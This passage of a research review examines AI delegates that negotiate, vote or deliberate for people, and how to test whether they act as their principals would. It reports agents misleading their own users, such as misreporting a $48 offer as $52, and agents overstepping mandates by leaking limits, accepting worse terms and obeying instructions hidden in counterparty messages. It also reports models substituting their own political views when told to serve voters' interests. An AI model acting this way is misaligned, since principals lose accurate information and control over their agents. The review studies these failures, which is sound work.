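People can also bargain with an AI's help instead of writing instructions and then waiting. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 participants trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An Advisor recommended a move, a Coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and a Delegate made the move for the player. On every turn, players could use the AI or act alone.

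The game comes from a companion study by Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Green chips are worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player privately learns what the other colours are worth to them, from $0.10 to $1.00. Suppose a blue chip is worth only $0.20 to its owner but $0.90 to someone else in the group, who offers a green chip for it. If they trade, the owner gains $0.30 and the other player gains $0.40. On each turn, one player proposes a trade, which either of the others can accept.

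Participants in the study by Zhu and colleagues preferred the Advisor (44 percent) to the Delegate (19 percent), but groups earned significantly more only when they had access to the Delegate. The estimated effect of using the Delegate was about 1.5 times the effect of having access to it, though this estimate is only suggestive. The Delegates proposed trades that benefited both sides instead of exploiting the other players, and this raised the surplus of unassisted players by 21.6 percent.

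Zhu and colleagues attribute the Delegate's better results to the lack of what they call a human filter. The AI's proposals created more value than players' own in all three games, but players with the Advisor or Coach changed or ignored these proposals. They went back to trading much as people do without help, avoiding risk and following social norms.

The filter is a problem for earnings, but it provides evidence about behavioural fidelity. When a player sees the AI's proposal and makes a different one, the AI would not have acted as they did. The Delegate earned more partly because it did not behave like the people it played for, so a more faithful one might have earned less. Players drafted a move before the Coach commented on it, so researchers could measure fidelity directly by comparing these drafts with what the Delegate would have proposed in the same position.

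In the companion study, people and language models earned similar amounts but bargained differently. Qian and colleagues had 216 people play for money, then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a program written for the game. In the version with three colours of chip, people achieved 59 percent of the highest possible total surplus and language models up to 62 percent. People proposed trades that looked fair, but others often rejected them. GPT-4o made larger concessions, which other copies of it usually accepted. The specialised program earned the most, up to 80 percent, and made self-interested offers that were also often rejected.

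GPT-4o gave away money it could have tried to keep, so its concessions are not hyper-rational. They would still be a problem for a person it represents who bargains harder. Both language models date from 2024. Models played only against models and people only against people, so the results do not show how people would have responded to GPT-4o's offers.

### When the agent can consult its user

An agent's behaviour can also depend on whether its user is there to consult. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents in the same negotiations when they have a written description of the user's preferences and when they have to ask a simulated user (GPT-5.6 Terra), who must also approve the final deal. Across 11,200 runs with seven games and eight models, agents with a user earned 13.7 percent more on average than agents with a written description.

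The gain came from what the user told the agent. It fell to 7.0 percent when the user took part only in the opening conversation, and disappeared when the user sent only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

Agents with a user also misled or pressured the other side about twice as often as agents without one, and in 14.3 percent of games they did the same to their own users. One agent reported an offer of $52 when the actual offer was $48. This behaviour continued even when the user gave only stock replies. It did not correlate with earnings, so a test that measured only money would not detect it.

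When a system relies on a principal's consent, its developer has to check what the delegate tells the principal, as well as whether it asks for approval. If a delegate invents a deadline and a woman approves a sale because of it, she has not made the choice she would have made with accurate information.

### Obeying a mandate

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tests obedience and consent directly with the SovereignNegotiation-Bench benchmark. Its 1,764 scenarios include refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The benchmark draws on agency law, which sets out what a human agent owes the person they represent, and covers five duties: loyalty, staying within one's authority, confidentiality, honesty and diligence. Liu uses the term "delegation fidelity" for how well an agent carries out such duties.

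Each agent's mandate has two thresholds. Suppose the woman from Ohio is selling her bicycle and tells her delegate never to accept less than $80 and to accept $100 or more without asking. If a buyer offers $90, the delegate has to ask her first. In the benchmark, a simple program plays the principal and approves any offer at or above the current limit. In 30 percent of situations, it tightens the limit partway through.

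An agent achieves "faithful success" if it reaches a deal within the mandate when one is possible, walks away when none is, and doesn't breach loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Liu reports honesty and diligence separately. The share of the available gain that the agent obtains is also a separate measure. For a seller, it is:

normalised surplus = (price − limit) ÷ (best price a faithful agent could get − limit)

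If the best possible price for the bicycle were $120, selling it for $110 would score 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75.

Across 17 open-weight models, faithful success ranged from 6 to 75 percent, compared with 92 percent for a careful agent that followed fixed rules. Models that made more deals generally had more faithful successes, but 48 percent of all agreements involved at least one breach.

The most common failure was revealing the principal's limit, which models did in 2 to 80 percent of episodes. They accepted terms worse than the limit in 1 to 26 percent. In one negotiation over a bill, an agent asked for a $165 credit but added that its client would file a complaint if they could not agree on at least $145, and got $145. When the rule-following agent revealed its limit in the same way, its normalised surplus fell from 0.70 to zero.

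Models also followed instructions hidden in the counterparty's messages, such as one to hand over a passport number, in 5 to 57 percent of the episodes that tested this. After the principal tightened the limit, 13 percent of agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

These figures probably don't describe the most advanced agents. Liu did not test commercial frontier models and ran most models with step-by-step reasoning off or reduced. The scripted counterparty also exploits any disclosure perfectly, which current language models often fail to do.

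A delegate's mandate can permit deals that its principal would not make. If one delegate sells the bicycle for $81 and another for $119, after asking where necessary, both stay within the woman's limits, though she might never have agreed to $81. Liu's benchmark cannot detect such unwanted deals because its principal never refuses an offer that meets the limit, whereas real people sometimes do, as in the ultimatum game.

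### An acceptable price and an unfair offer

Suppose the woman wants to save time, so she lowers the second threshold and tells her delegate to accept any offer of $80 or more. She tells it that she wants cash, a polite conversation and a sale this week. The delegate also has her answers to an earlier questionnaire, in which she said she would never turn down a good price just because the buyer gained more than she did.

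A delegate is selling a woman's bicycle, which is worth $80 to her and $180 to the buyer. The buyer's agent politely offers $85 in cash and mentions that its client would otherwise have to pay $180 in a shop. The delegate accepts, but the woman would have refused the same offer if the buyer had made it to her in person. The sale creates $100 of value, of which she gets $5 and the buyer $95, and she would rather keep the bicycle than accept that split. Her questionnaire answers did not reveal this, but an ultimatum game might have, if she had turned down an offer of 50 cents out of $10.

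| Measure | Result of accepting $85 |
|---|---|
| Money earned | $5 more than the bicycle is worth to her |
| Obedience | Within the mandate |
| Agreement with her stated answers | Complete |
| Satisfaction | Perhaps high, unless she learns about the $180 |
| Behavioural fidelity | A miss, because she would have refused |

If she had kept the $100 threshold, the delegate would have had to ask, and she could have said no. Asking for consent can therefore correct a delegate's bad predictions about its principal, as long as the delegate asks often enough and reports the offer accurately. But each question takes some of the time she wanted to save.

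She could also add a rule, such as refusing any deal that gives the buyer more than three-quarters of the gain. That would have prevented this sale, but only because the buyer's agent mentioned the shop price. It would not help with a buyer who lies about a scratch to get a discount. It also would not help if a neighbour's child had only $70. She would happily sell the child the bicycle below her stated limit, but the mandate would make the delegate refuse. Imas and colleagues make the same point about prompts in general, comparing them to incomplete contracts because nobody can write instructions for every contingency.

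The delegate in the example predicted her choice wrongly, but that doesn't settle whether she would want it to turn down $5 on her behalf.

### Comparing a delegate with its own principal

These studies compare agents with other agents, groups of people, instructions, or what people said they liked, so none of them tests behavioural fidelity.

| Study | What it measured | Comparison with the principal's own choices |
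|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Project Deal | Deals, prices, satisfaction, effect of aggressive instructions | None |
| Anthropic, Project Swap | Agreement on book rankings, trading results | With stated rankings only |
| Imas and colleagues | Money earned | With people bargaining as a group |
| Zhu and colleagues | Money earned, preferred kind of help | Indirect, through the AI proposals that players changed or ignored |
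| Qian and colleagues | Money earned, bargaining style | With people as a group; the agents had no principals |
| Pan and colleagues | Money earned, tactics, misleading behaviour | None, since the users were simulated |
| Liu | Obedience, disclosure, money earned | None, since a program played the principal |

As a small addition to Project Deal, Anthropic could have shown participants some of the offers their agents received and asked whether they would accept, before they learned what the agents had done. To incentivise these choices, it could have told participants that it would carry out some of their decisions in place of their agents'.

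The baseline would be a rule that accepts every offer meeting the person's stated limit. If a delegate predicted people's decisions no better than this rule, the rest of the interview would not have improved its predictions. Project Deal's participants mostly traded small items with colleagues and may rarely have refused a price within their limit, so the test should also include offers like the one for the bicycle, which meet the seller's limit but give nearly all of the gain to the buyer.

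## AI delegates that vote or deliberate for a person

In a negotiation, a researcher can show the principal the offer the delegate received and see whether the principal accepts it. In an election, ballots are secret, so researchers compare the predicted vote with the vote people report in a survey. A reported vote is often easy to guess from other answers, such as the person's ideology. Predicting it is therefore more like predicting other survey answers than predicting a choice in a paid game.

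### Turnout and tactical voting

Voting also involves behaviour. A person may prefer one candidate but stay at home, vote for their second choice because their favourite can't win, or change their mind after talking to a neighbour. A delegate that knows only which candidate the person prefers could get all of these wrong.

Two recent studies leave most of these cases out. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) predicts votes in American presidential elections but excludes people who did not vote or who chose a third party, although supporters of small parties have the most reason to vote tactically. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) uses a German survey of 7,337 people but analyses only the 6,022 who said they had voted, since the others had no vote to compare with the model's advice.

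Predictions of turnout can depend heavily on the model. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), four OpenAI models estimated each survey respondent's chance of voting from a sociodemographic profile. The smallest, GPT-4.1-nano, gave 61 percent of respondents a zero chance. GPT-4o-mini did so for fewer than 3 percent, and the two larger models never did. A developer who used GPT-4.1-nano's predictions to decide which delegates should vote would exclude most of the people those delegates represent.

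A delegate that votes for someone who never votes departs from that person's behavior, even if it picks the candidate they prefer, but its developer may want this. *Generative AI voting* (2024) examines AI representatives for people likely to abstain because of low trust, low engagement or poor digital skills. In a vote on city projects, these representatives helped restore the result that full turnout would have produced. Representing absent voters who were usually more active made almost no difference.

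### Predicting reported votes

Qi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B profiles of participants in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, listing each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. For 2020, both models predicted about 85 percent of individual votes correctly. Claude's overall Democratic share was within 3.1 percentage points of the reported share, and Llama's was within 1.4. The 85 percent accuracy is hard to judge without a comparison, because a rule that used only ideology might also do well.

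The errors for particular groups were much larger. The table shows the predicted Democratic share minus the reported share, in percentage points. A negative number means the model predicted too few Democratic votes.

| Group | Model | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Claude | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Men | Llama | −12.0 | −13.7 | −2.7 |
| At most a high school education | Claude | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |
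| At most a high school education | Llama | −11.0 | −16.2 | −6.3 |

Claude also predicted too many Democratic votes among women, so the overall error stayed small, but the predicted gap between men and women was about three times the real one. When the profile stated only a person's gender, Claude predicted the same vote for every man and the same vote for every woman, each time it answered.

More information about a person could make predictions less fair. Leaving gender out of the profile cut the largest error for men or women by 42 percent with Claude and 22 percent with Llama, without making either model significantly less accurate. Leaving out race had the opposite effect, moving Claude's predicted Democratic share among Black voters from within 1 point of the reported share to 18.5 points below it.

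Qi and colleagues also told the models not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community. With this instruction, Claude's error for Native American voters in 2020 rose from 12.4 to 25.8 points. That group had only 89 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the instruction clearly did not solve the problem.

### Choosing policies instead of candidates

Voters usually have to accept a candidate's whole programme, including the parts they dislike. Supporters of augmented democracy want software agents to help people express a view on each policy separately, which most people wouldn't have time to do themselves. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests whether language models could act as such agents.

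In an online experiment during the 2022 presidential election, 267 Brazilians made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. These choices are stated answers, since they had no consequences. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six models on the choices of half the participants, then had the models predict the other half's choices from a short profile of each person's politics, age, sex, education and location.

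Llama 2 was right 77 percent of the time and three other models about 70 percent, while random guesses would be right 50 percent of the time. Gudiño-Rosero compares the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and right-wing participants always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65 to 77 percent of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction.

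But the bundle rule is a weak baseline. The models had trained on other people's choices among the same 67 proposals, so they could have learned which proposals were popular with almost everyone. A stronger baseline would always choose whichever proposal the participants in the training data preferred.

The results for the whole group also suggest that popularity mattered. Gudiño-Rosero scored each proposal by how often people chose it:

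win rate = times participants chose the proposal ÷ times it appeared in a pair

Win rates from a random 5 percent of participants, or about 13 people, explained roughly 30 percent of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75 percent. With a 25 percent sample, adding predictions raised the figure by only 7 to 10 percentage points. Changing which facts the profiles included made little difference, as one would expect if the models had mostly learned what people in general preferred. That knowledge could help a government estimate public opinion from a small survey, but these results don't show that a delegate could represent someone with unusual views.

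All six models predicted the choices of liberals and college graduates more accurately than those of other participants. Delegates built on these models would more often vote against the wishes of conservatives and people without degrees.

### Advice on how to vote

Atkinson and Saproza asked Gemini 3 Flash which party each German voter should support, rather than which one they did support. They gave it each person's positions on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, and how important each issue was to that person, but not the person's age or education. The files also listed the party each person had voted for, which may have influenced Gemini's advice, although the prompt asked for a recommendation based on the person's positions and priorities.

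The researchers measured how well a party suited a voter with a score they call congruence:

congruence = −(sum over the issues of importance × distance between voter and party)

A perfect match scores zero. If a voter is at 9 on the immigration scale, a party is at 7, and the voter rates the issue's importance at 5, that issue lowers the score by 10. The parties' positions came from a survey of political experts.

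The party Gemini recommended matched the one people voted for only a little over a third of the time, so it would be a poor simulation of voters. But for just over half of them, the recommended party was closer to their views than the one they had chosen, while for about 12 percent it was further away. The improvement was largest for people with little education or little interest in politics.

The advice also had a bias that individual voters would struggle to notice. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of people, although it was the most congruent party for only about 19 percent, and 15 percent said they had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to fewer than 2 percent, although it was the most congruent party for 5 percent. Gemini received the voters' details in batches of 20, so one person's answers may have affected the advice for another.

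Congruence on three issues is also a narrow measure of what someone wants. A voter may reject the party closest to her on those issues because she distrusts its leader or thinks it can't win. The score would count her vote as a mistake, and a delegate that followed the score would override her deliberate choice.

### Representing someone in a discussion

A group can also reach a decision by discussing it. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that a good representative does not need to repeat what a person would have said. It needs to bring about an outcome that is equally good for the participants. They measure how far a set of representatives falls short of this:

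discrepancy = largest difference between expected payoffs with the real people and with their representatives

A payoff is how much a participant values the outcome, and the largest difference is the worst case across the decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes considered. The discrepancy is zero if a representative uses different words from the person but leads the group to an equally good agreement, and it could be large if the representative repeats most of the person's words but omits their main objection.

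This definition is more demanding than matching a single reply, because small errors can build up over a discussion. But it can be too lenient. In an election with millions of voters, one vote almost never changes the result, so a delegate that voted against its principal's wishes would have a discrepancy close to zero, even though the vote would count as a miss under behavioural fidelity.

Jarrett and colleagues tested their idea on discussions among groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. An AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on, the participants criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The dataset covers 1,662 discussions and 2,290 people.

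The researchers fine-tuned two language models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, to write a person's criticism of the mediator's draft, given the draft, the question and the person's real opinion. They tested the models on people and questions that were not in the training data. In one example, a participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The smaller model's response only expressed agreement with the draft, while the larger model's response included the participant's concern.

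To judge the outcome, the researchers replaced one participant's criticism, or the whole group's, with criticism from the AI representatives. The mediator then revised the statement again, and another model predicted how much each participant would agree with it. Predicted agreement fell little or not at all when the representatives were fine-tuned, but fell significantly when they were not. Fine-tuning and the larger model also did better when a separate model compared the statements directly.

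Replacing only one person's criticism had little effect on how similar the statements seemed, whichever model wrote the replacement. Jarrett and colleagues think this is because their mediator's statements tend not to reflect unusual criticisms. A representative can therefore score well partly because the person's own criticism would have had little effect anyway. The participants did not rate the new statements, and the representatives never had to write an opinion from scratch. Jarrett and colleagues intend their method for simulating decisions, not for replacing people in them.

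### Agents that change their minds

People may also change their minds during a discussion, and a delegate would have to change its position when the person it represents would. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested whether discussion itself changes simulated people's positions. They put six Korean personas in a group, with three on each side of a policy question. Over three rounds, between 35 and 50 percent of the personas changed sides.

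The researchers then repeated the test without letting the agents see what the others had written. In five of the six models tested, the groups ended with nearly the same average split as before, so much of the change in position did not depend on reading other agents' arguments. Adding a one-line reminder of each agent's starting position to the prompt sharply reduced the number that changed sides.

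Jang and colleagues built agents from the survey records of 498 people connected with a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The agents did not reproduce the panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed. This compares groups, but delegates that get a group's starting opinions wrong must also be wrong about many of its members.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates already deliberate for real users. An agent interviews each user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions without them, write an opinion on their behalf, and rank statements that the group might adopt. Users can edit or withdraw anything the agent writes, and a weekly email shows them the contribution that another model rates as most likely to misrepresent them.

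Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from their notes than when they first interviewed the user about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 with notes and 0.649 after interviews, where 1 means identical. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

The comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may hold more varied views than other users. But the results are consistent with a simple explanation, that when an agent's notes contain little about a topic, it writes what the model would have written for anyone.

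### How much to tell a representative

If a representative fills the gaps with the model's own assumptions, its principal has to decide how much effort to spend on filling them first. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this decision mathematically for two people, Alice and Bob. A single number describes what each of them wants, and each has a representative that combines what they reveal with the model's prior, its assumption about people in general:

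representative's position = λ × true preference + (1 − λ) × model's prior

The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Each person wants to minimise a loss that includes the effort of revealing information:

loss = (true preference − group decision)² + cost of revealing information

Suppose preferences range from 0 to 10 and the model's prior is 5. Alice wants 8, while Bob wants either 8 or 2. In the simplest version of the model, λ equals the share of information someone reveals, and the cost is −ln(1 − share revealed). The table shows the equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only how much they reveal.

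| | Bob also wants 8 | Bob wants 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that each reveals | 67% | 89% |
| Representatives' positions | 7 and 7 | 7.7 and 2.3 |
| Group decision | 7 | 5 |
| Decision if both took part in person | 8 | 5 |

When they agree, anything Bob reveals also moves the decision towards what Alice wants, so she can save effort by revealing less. Bob reasons the same way, and they end up with 7 although both want 8. They would both be better off if each revealed about 76 percent, but then either could gain by revealing a little less. When they disagree, each reveals more to stop the other from pulling the decision away, and the remaining errors of their two representatives cancel out.

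No one reveals everything in this model, because the last details take too much effort. Representatives can still be worthwhile if taking part in person is burdensome enough. In the example where both want 8, each person's total loss with representatives is about 2.1, so they should use them if attending would mean a larger loss.

The model lets Alice withhold information but not lie, although claiming to want 10 would move the average closer to 8. It also has only two people, whereas in a national election each person has much less influence on the result, and so less reason to spend an hour explaining their views to a delegate. Atkinson and Saproza describe the same lack of incentive to learn about parties' policies. If most people tell their delegates very little, the delegates' priors could determine many of the votes.

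### When small errors change the result

Whether delegates' mistakes matter to an election depends on which voters they affect. Suppose 52 percent of people support a proposal and 48 percent oppose it. The share of delegates voting in favour is:

delegates in favour = 52 × (1 − error rate among supporters) + 48 × error rate among opponents

| Error rate among supporters | Error rate among opponents | Accuracy | Delegates in favour |
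|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90% | 51.6% |
| 15% | 5% | 89.8% | 46.6% |

In the first case, errors shift 5.2 points from supporters to opponents and 4.8 points back, so the proposal still passes. In the second, they shift 7.8 points to opponents and only 2.4 back, so it fails. The two sets of delegates are almost equally accurate, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. An overall error of more than 2 points against the majority is enough to reverse this result, and Claude's overall error in the 2020 election data was 3.1 points.

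Random errors matter less as the electorate grows. If a million voters each had a delegate with an independent 10 percent chance of error, the proposal would get 516,000 votes on average. Random errors would typically shift that total by only about 300 votes, so the proposal would almost certainly pass. With 100 voters, it would lose about a quarter of the time.

This protection disappears if the delegates make the same mistakes. Delegates built on one model share its training, its generalizations about each kind of person, and its interpretation of the ballot question. If the model wrongly predicts that men without degrees oppose a proposal, the delegates can cast thousands of wrong votes in the same direction. Repeating the prediction does not help much. In the study by Qi and colleagues, Claude predicted the same vote all five times for more than 99 percent of people, so taking the majority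 answer left the errors in place.

Using several models may not help much either. Claude and Llama made similar errors about men and about people with less education. On Habermolt, agents that users hosted elsewhere, presumably with a wider range of models, gave opinions as alike as those from the website's own agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer in standard tests, and that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Those tests mostly use questions with correct answers, so the pattern might be weaker for political preferences.

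*Generative AI voting* reports a more encouraging finding. According to Qi and colleagues' summary, AI representatives agreed with people more consistently on the collective result than on individual choices, under several voting methods. The two findings are compatible, because combining votes cancels out errors in different directions but not errors in the same direction. A bias that would reverse a close result can also leave the winner unchanged when the margin is wide.

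Political bias in the model is a likely source of errors in the same direction. In the mega-study by Peng and colleagues, for example, digital twins were more willing than people to pay taxes for better healthcare. Suppose 49 percent of voters support such a tax. If delegates vote yes for all of the supporters but also for 5 percent of the opponents, the tax passes with almost 52 percent of the vote, even though more than 97 percent of the delegates voted as their principals wanted.

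## What to test before a simulated person is allowed to act

Suppose a developer has built a simulation of the woman from Ohio that reproduces her survey answers well, and now wants it to sell her bicycle. The argument for letting it do so has four premises:

1. The simulation answers survey questions it has not seen much as she does.
2. A simulation that answers surveys as she does will also choose as she does.
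3. If it chooses as she does in a test, it will do the same with real buyers.
4. She wants a delegate that does what she would do.

Good survey results support only the claim that a simulation can reproduce a person's answers. The evidence mainly weakens the step from answers to choices. Park and colleagues found that adding interviews and survey answers to the prompt improved the simulations' survey answers but not their choices in paid games. It did not make the simulations less hyper-rational either, and they remained more so than the participants themselves.

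These were five games with small stakes, and the carefully chosen questions of Falk and colleagues did predict paid choices. But a developer can't assume that improving a simulation's survey answers also improves its choices. *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) argues that a model can be a useful stand-in for people on one behavioural question and a poor one on another, so researchers should validate it on the behaviour they care about.

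### Agents tested on their principals' own choices

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) did this for lotteries. In the study, 267 American adults had to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then write instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. They then made choices for 13 new pairs themselves. One randomly drawn decision, made by either the participant or an agent, determined a bonus, so participants had a reason both to choose carefully and to write useful instructions.

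The agents used Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often each prediction matched the participants' own choices between the new pairs.

| Information used | Match with the person's choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 earlier choices | 73% |
| The 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| The 13 earlier choices, in a standard economic model of risk | 75% |

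Knowing someone's earlier choices clearly helped, and two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the written instructions. The agent that saw the earlier choices was right 99 percent of the time on easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, and about 70 percent of the time on the rest. Ellis and Huang compare the agents with random guessing and the economic model, but not with a retest or the most common choice, so the share of headroom gained is unknown. The new lotteries also closely resembled the old ones, so the results provide little evidence about transfer to a different kind of decision.

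Written instructions did worse mainly because people struggled to describe their own preferences, especially people whose choices broke the standard theory. For example, someone may prefer a guaranteed prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer the larger prize when the chances fall to 25 and 20 percent. The theory says that dividing both chances by four should not change the preference. Each reversal of this kind lowered the match rate by 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 points for the agent with past choices.

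Participants also chose which of the two agents should act for them. When one agent later did better, only 56 percent of participants had picked it, which is not significantly better than chance. This is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it seems, because the agents disagreed on only a quarter of the questions, or about three per person, so luck could easily determine which one scored higher.

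### Copying her choices or serving her interests

Suppose the woman has told her delegate that she wants to spend less, but she often buys shoes late at night. A delegate that copied her choices would buy the shoes, and she might prefer one that didn't. In *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish revealed preferences, the tastes that would explain what someone does, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. The two are more likely to differ when, for example, a choice is complex or unfamiliar. Beshears and colleagues count what people say they want, and what they would want if well informed, as evidence about their interests.

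On this view, a survey answer that predicts a person's behaviour badly could still guide her delegate well, because it may record how she would like to behave. She might also want a delegate that earns more than she would, as the Delegates in the chip-trading game did.

But not every choice that costs her money is a lapse. She refused $85 for her bicycle because the buyer would have gained $95 and she would have gained $5. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) criticises economists for using a single preference ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, idea of what should be done, and actual choices. He argues that people sometimes act on a commitment, even at the expense of their own welfare. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes him as saying that a choice may reflect "a compromise among a variety of considerations". A delegate that treated her refusal as a mistake and corrected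 it would be acting against her wishes.

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct the underlying preferences. Their objection applies to a developer who claims the woman would have taken the $85 if she had thought clearly. Her refusal alone is not evidence of a hidden preference for accepting.

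Economists have not agreed on an alternative. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) compares several ways of judging welfare when people's choices are not coherent, and notes that most equate welfare with well-being. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) asks whether economists can judge such people's welfare without imposing a view of what is good for them.

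The same danger arises when a model has to decide what is good for someone. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 fictional American voters in *From Delegates to Trustees*. In political theory, a "delegate" is a representative who repeats constituents' views, while a "trustee" relies on their own judgement. Four models first predicted how each voter would vote on various policies. They then estimated how much each voter would benefit over time from a yes or a no, and voted for the option with the greater estimated benefit.

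When the models gave the long term the most weight, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent, in line with expert consensus. But support for more immigration, on which experts disagree, also rose, from 59 to 92 percent, moving closer to the position the models took when they had no voter to represent. The shifts were largest for Republican and low-income voters. The voters were fictional, so nobody could ask whether they endorsed the votes, but the results suggest that a model told to serve someone's interests may substitute its own positions.

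A developer's choice of model could also unintentionally affect whether an agent follows a person's instructions or her past choices when the two conflict. Ellis and Huang looked at cases where instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries. When an agent had both, it followed the instructions 67 percent of the time with Claude and 49 percent with GPT-5.4.

The developer should instead ask her what she wants from the delegate, using concrete cases such as the $85 offer, and test for that.

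| What she wants | What to compare the delegate's decisions with |
|---|---|
| The choices she would make | Her own choices with real money at stake |
| The choices she would stand by | Her choices after she has seen the consequences and had time to reconsider |
| As much money as possible, within her limits | The money she earns when she bargains herself, plus a check that the delegate keeps to her limits |

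Passing one of these tests does not justify giving a system authority that depends on another. Someone who lets a delegate haggle because it gets better prices than she does has not agreed to let it decide how much she gives to charity. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) describes an "authorization gap", in which a system stays within a broad permission but does something the person would not have endorsed. It adds that the more closely a system resembles someone, the more likely others are to mistake its decisions for that person's own.

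*From Role to Person* (2026) takes the stricter view that a digital stand-in may represent someone in their absence but should never take actions on their behalf. That would prevent unwanted sales but give up the time and money a delegate can save. Many people seem to want something in between. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), 289 American adults considered 45 everyday and work tasks. In their written comments, they tended to prefer letting AI do much of the work while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision.

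There is also a theoretical reason to limit a delegate to certain decisions. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers an agent that shares its principal's goals but has different information. The principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she totally trusts the agent, meaning that whenever she learns it expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect that too. She might trust it in this way about the price of bicycles but not about whether a buyer will turn up with the cash.

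### Designing the test

To test a delegate that is supposed to choose as its user would, the developer needs the user's own choices of the kind the delegate will make. The developer could show her 60 offers for things she really wants to sell and carry out one of her decisions, picked at random. None of her decisions should go into the delegate's prompt, and she should not know that they will be used to score it. Ellis and Huang did not tell their participants this, since they might otherwise have chosen whatever agreed with their instructions.

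She and the delegate need comparable information, as *Work Agents* (2026) recommends for digital twins that make professional judgements. If only the delegate knows what the buyer would pay in a shop, she and the delegate may disagree because of that fact rather than because the delegate has misjudged her.

Some weeks later, she should decide on some of the same offers again, as a retest. Brunet proposes comparing a simulation with the whole range of responses a person might give, and calls this "climate fidelity" because forecasters can predict the climate much further ahead than the weather. If she accepts offers of $90 seven times out of ten, a good delegate should estimate the probability that she accepts at about 0.7, even though it must still either accept or refuse.

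The delegate should also beat a rule that accepts every offer above her stated limit, and a generic agent that has the same model, task and limit but knows nothing else about her. If the generic agent does as well, the developer has no reason to collect her survey answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, 2026), 1,396 people said what they valued in AI responses and then rated some. Personal information improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. The study shows how little personal information can add, though the choices were about chatbot replies, not money.

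The test should also vary the buyers' tactics, because a test with only cooperative buyers would miss many failures. Liu put agents through the same situations with counterparties that used different tactics. On average, the 17 models achieved faithful success in 38 percent of cases when the counterparty was cooperative, 30 percent when it opened with a very low offer, 29 percent when it refused to make concessions, and 25 percent when it hid instructions in its messages. False deadlines made almost no difference.

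The developer could also test the effect of wording by describing an $85 offer as either $5 above the person's minimum or $15 below her asking price. If she accepts one and refuses the other, a delegate meant to copy her choices should do the same, but one meant to make the choices she would stand by should treat both descriptions alike. The developer should repeat the tests whenever the underlying model changes, since a new version may behave differently.

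Next, the developer should weight the errors by how much money they cost the seller. Suppose two delegates each match her decisions on 54 of the 60 offers, an accuracy of 90 percent. One wrongly refuses six offers, and each refusal makes her wait a few more days, which she counts as a $3 loss. The other wrongly accepts six offers, each $25 below the least she would have taken from that buyer. The first delegate's errors cost her $18 in total, and the second's cost her $150.

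The same costs can determine when the delegate has to consult her:

ask if: chance of a wrong decision × cost of a wrong decision > cost of asking

When an interruption costs her $1, the delegate should ask her before accepting an offer if there is at least a 4 percent chance that she would refuse it. It needs to ask before refusing an offer only if there is more than a one-in-three chance that she would accept it. This rule works only if the delegate's probabilities are accurate, meaning that she would accept about 90 percent of the offers to which it assigns a 90 percent chance of acceptance.

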